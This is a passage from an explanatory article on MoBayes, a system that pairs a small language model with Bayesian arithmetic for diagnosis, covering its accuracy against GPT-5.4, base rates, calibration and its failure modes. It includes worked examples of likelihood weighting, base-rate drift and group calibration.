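Hesitant replies count for less. Suppose 80% of people with disease A have a fever, compared with 10% of people with disease B. A clear "yes" multiplies the odds of A over B by eight. For "I think so", the program gives the reply a weight of 0.5 and mixes each percentage with a neutral value of 1:

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.90 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.6

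So the hesitant reply multiplies the odds by only 1.6.

The researchers compared a version using GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap model, with the much larger GPT-5.4 working alone. Both questioned the same 50 simulated patients:

| Patient's disease | Patients | Correct with MoBayes | Correct with GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 18 (90%) | 11 (55%) |
| Medium | 17 | 12 (71%) | 12 (71%) |
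| Rare | 13 | 9 (69%) | 7 (54%) |
| All | 50 | 39 (78%) | 30 (60%) |

A consultation with MoBayes cost about 1.4 cents, compared with 19.6 cents for GPT-5.4. But MoBayes's advantage on rare diseases is a difference of two patients, and MoBayes did worse on rare diseases than on common ones. GPT-5.4's weakness on rare diseases, which the researchers stress, is barely visible in this count. The weakness is clearer among the patients for whom GPT-5.4 committed to a diagnosis. The model was right for 9 of 15 with a common disease and 5 of 10 with a rare one.

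MoBayes also had a shorter list to choose from, with 49 diseases that included the right answer. The list alone doesn't seem to explain its success, because in a test with 100 patients, GPT-5.4-nano got 40% right with only the list and 82% right with MoBayes.

The quality of the stored figures may matter more. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote the figures for 18 diseases, and the simulated patients also came from its estimates. MoBayes then got 70% right and GPT-5.4 alone got 72%. The researchers count this as a success because the small model matched a far more expensive one. The result also suggests that much of the earlier advantage came from good data.

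### Did the base rates help?

The researchers also ran MoBayes with every disease starting at the same probability, which amounts to deliberate base-rate neglect. It was right for 35 of 50 patients, the same number as when it started from the real frequencies. With equal starting probabilities, it was right for two more patients with rare diseases and two fewer with diseases of medium frequency. When it started from frequencies adjusted for the patient's age and sex, it was right for 37.

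Base rates still matter in medicine. The program asked at least 12 questions, and a dozen informative answers can outweigh almost any starting probability. A woman with a positive mammogram has only one piece of evidence, so the base rate matters far more in her case. Rare diseases were also well represented among the simulated patients, which favours equal starting probabilities.

Correct arithmetic doesn't guarantee calibrated results either. When MoBayes gave a disease a probability of at least 95%, it was right for 28 of 32 patients, or 88%. With so few patients, the gap could be chance, but another likely cause is that the program assumes symptoms occur independently among patients with the same disease, the kind of unchecked assumption Koehler warned about. If fever and chills usually occur together and each alone would multiply the odds of a disease by eight, the program multiplies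 the odds by 64 when a patient has both, although the second symptom adds little evidence.

### What can still go wrong

The language model can pass on wrong facts about the patient. Of 83 wrong diagnoses examined across six versions of MoBayes, 41 were cases where the system had repeatedly recorded symptoms that the patient didn't have. Only 16 involved stored figures that couldn't separate the diseases. Better language models made fewer recording errors, so these errors may become less common as models improve.

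A patient may also leave out facts, such as a medicine or a family history of cancer, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues' results suggest that asking the model how sure it is may not reveal the gap. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) proposes MedConf, a method that bases confidence on which facts support a diagnosis, which contradict it and which are absent. MoBayes deals with missing facts by asking questions, but it can't use information that a patient volunteers in reply to a different question. For example, if someone mentions chest pain when asked about a cough, MoBayes can use that fact only if a later question covers it.

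The stored figures may describe a different population from the patients they are used on. When the researchers used figures written by GPT-5.4 on patients generated by Google's Gemini 3.1, accuracy fell from 70% to 52%. When they swapped the two models' roles, it fell from 64% to 42%. The drop was partly because the models had listed different symptoms. A hospital that installed a system built on another country's records could have a similar problem.

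Base rates also go out of date. Suppose 10% of people with a cough have a certain infection in January but only 0.5% do in July, and a positive test multiplies the odds of infection by eight. The chance of infection after a positive test is 47% in January and about 4% in July. Even with correct arithmetic, a chatbot that still used January's base rate in July would overstate the risk about twelvefold.

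A tool can even be perfectly calibrated overall and wrong for everyone who uses it. In this invented example, a calculator tells 1,000 people that their risk of a complication after surgery is 10%:

| Group | People | Stated risk | Complications | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without diabetes | 800 | 10% | 48 | 6% |
| With diabetes | 200 | 10% | 52 | 26% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10% |

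The expected calibration error is zero because 100 of the 1,000 people had complications, which matches the predicted 10%. But people with diabetes have more than two and a half times the risk they were told. If surgeons took extra precautions for anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, all 200 people with diabetes would miss out on them.

The Brier score favours separate figures for the two groups, but only slightly. Telling everyone 10% gives an average penalty of 0.090, and telling each group its own risk gives 0.084. Training on the overall score therefore does little to make a model learn the difference, and even less if the group is smaller.

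The remedy is to check calibration separately for each group that might differ, such as older people or those with another illness. Each group needs many patients. If 20 people each have a true 10% risk of a complication, there is about a 12% chance that none of them has one and a 13% chance that four or more do, so 20 people are too few to tell whether the stated risk was right.
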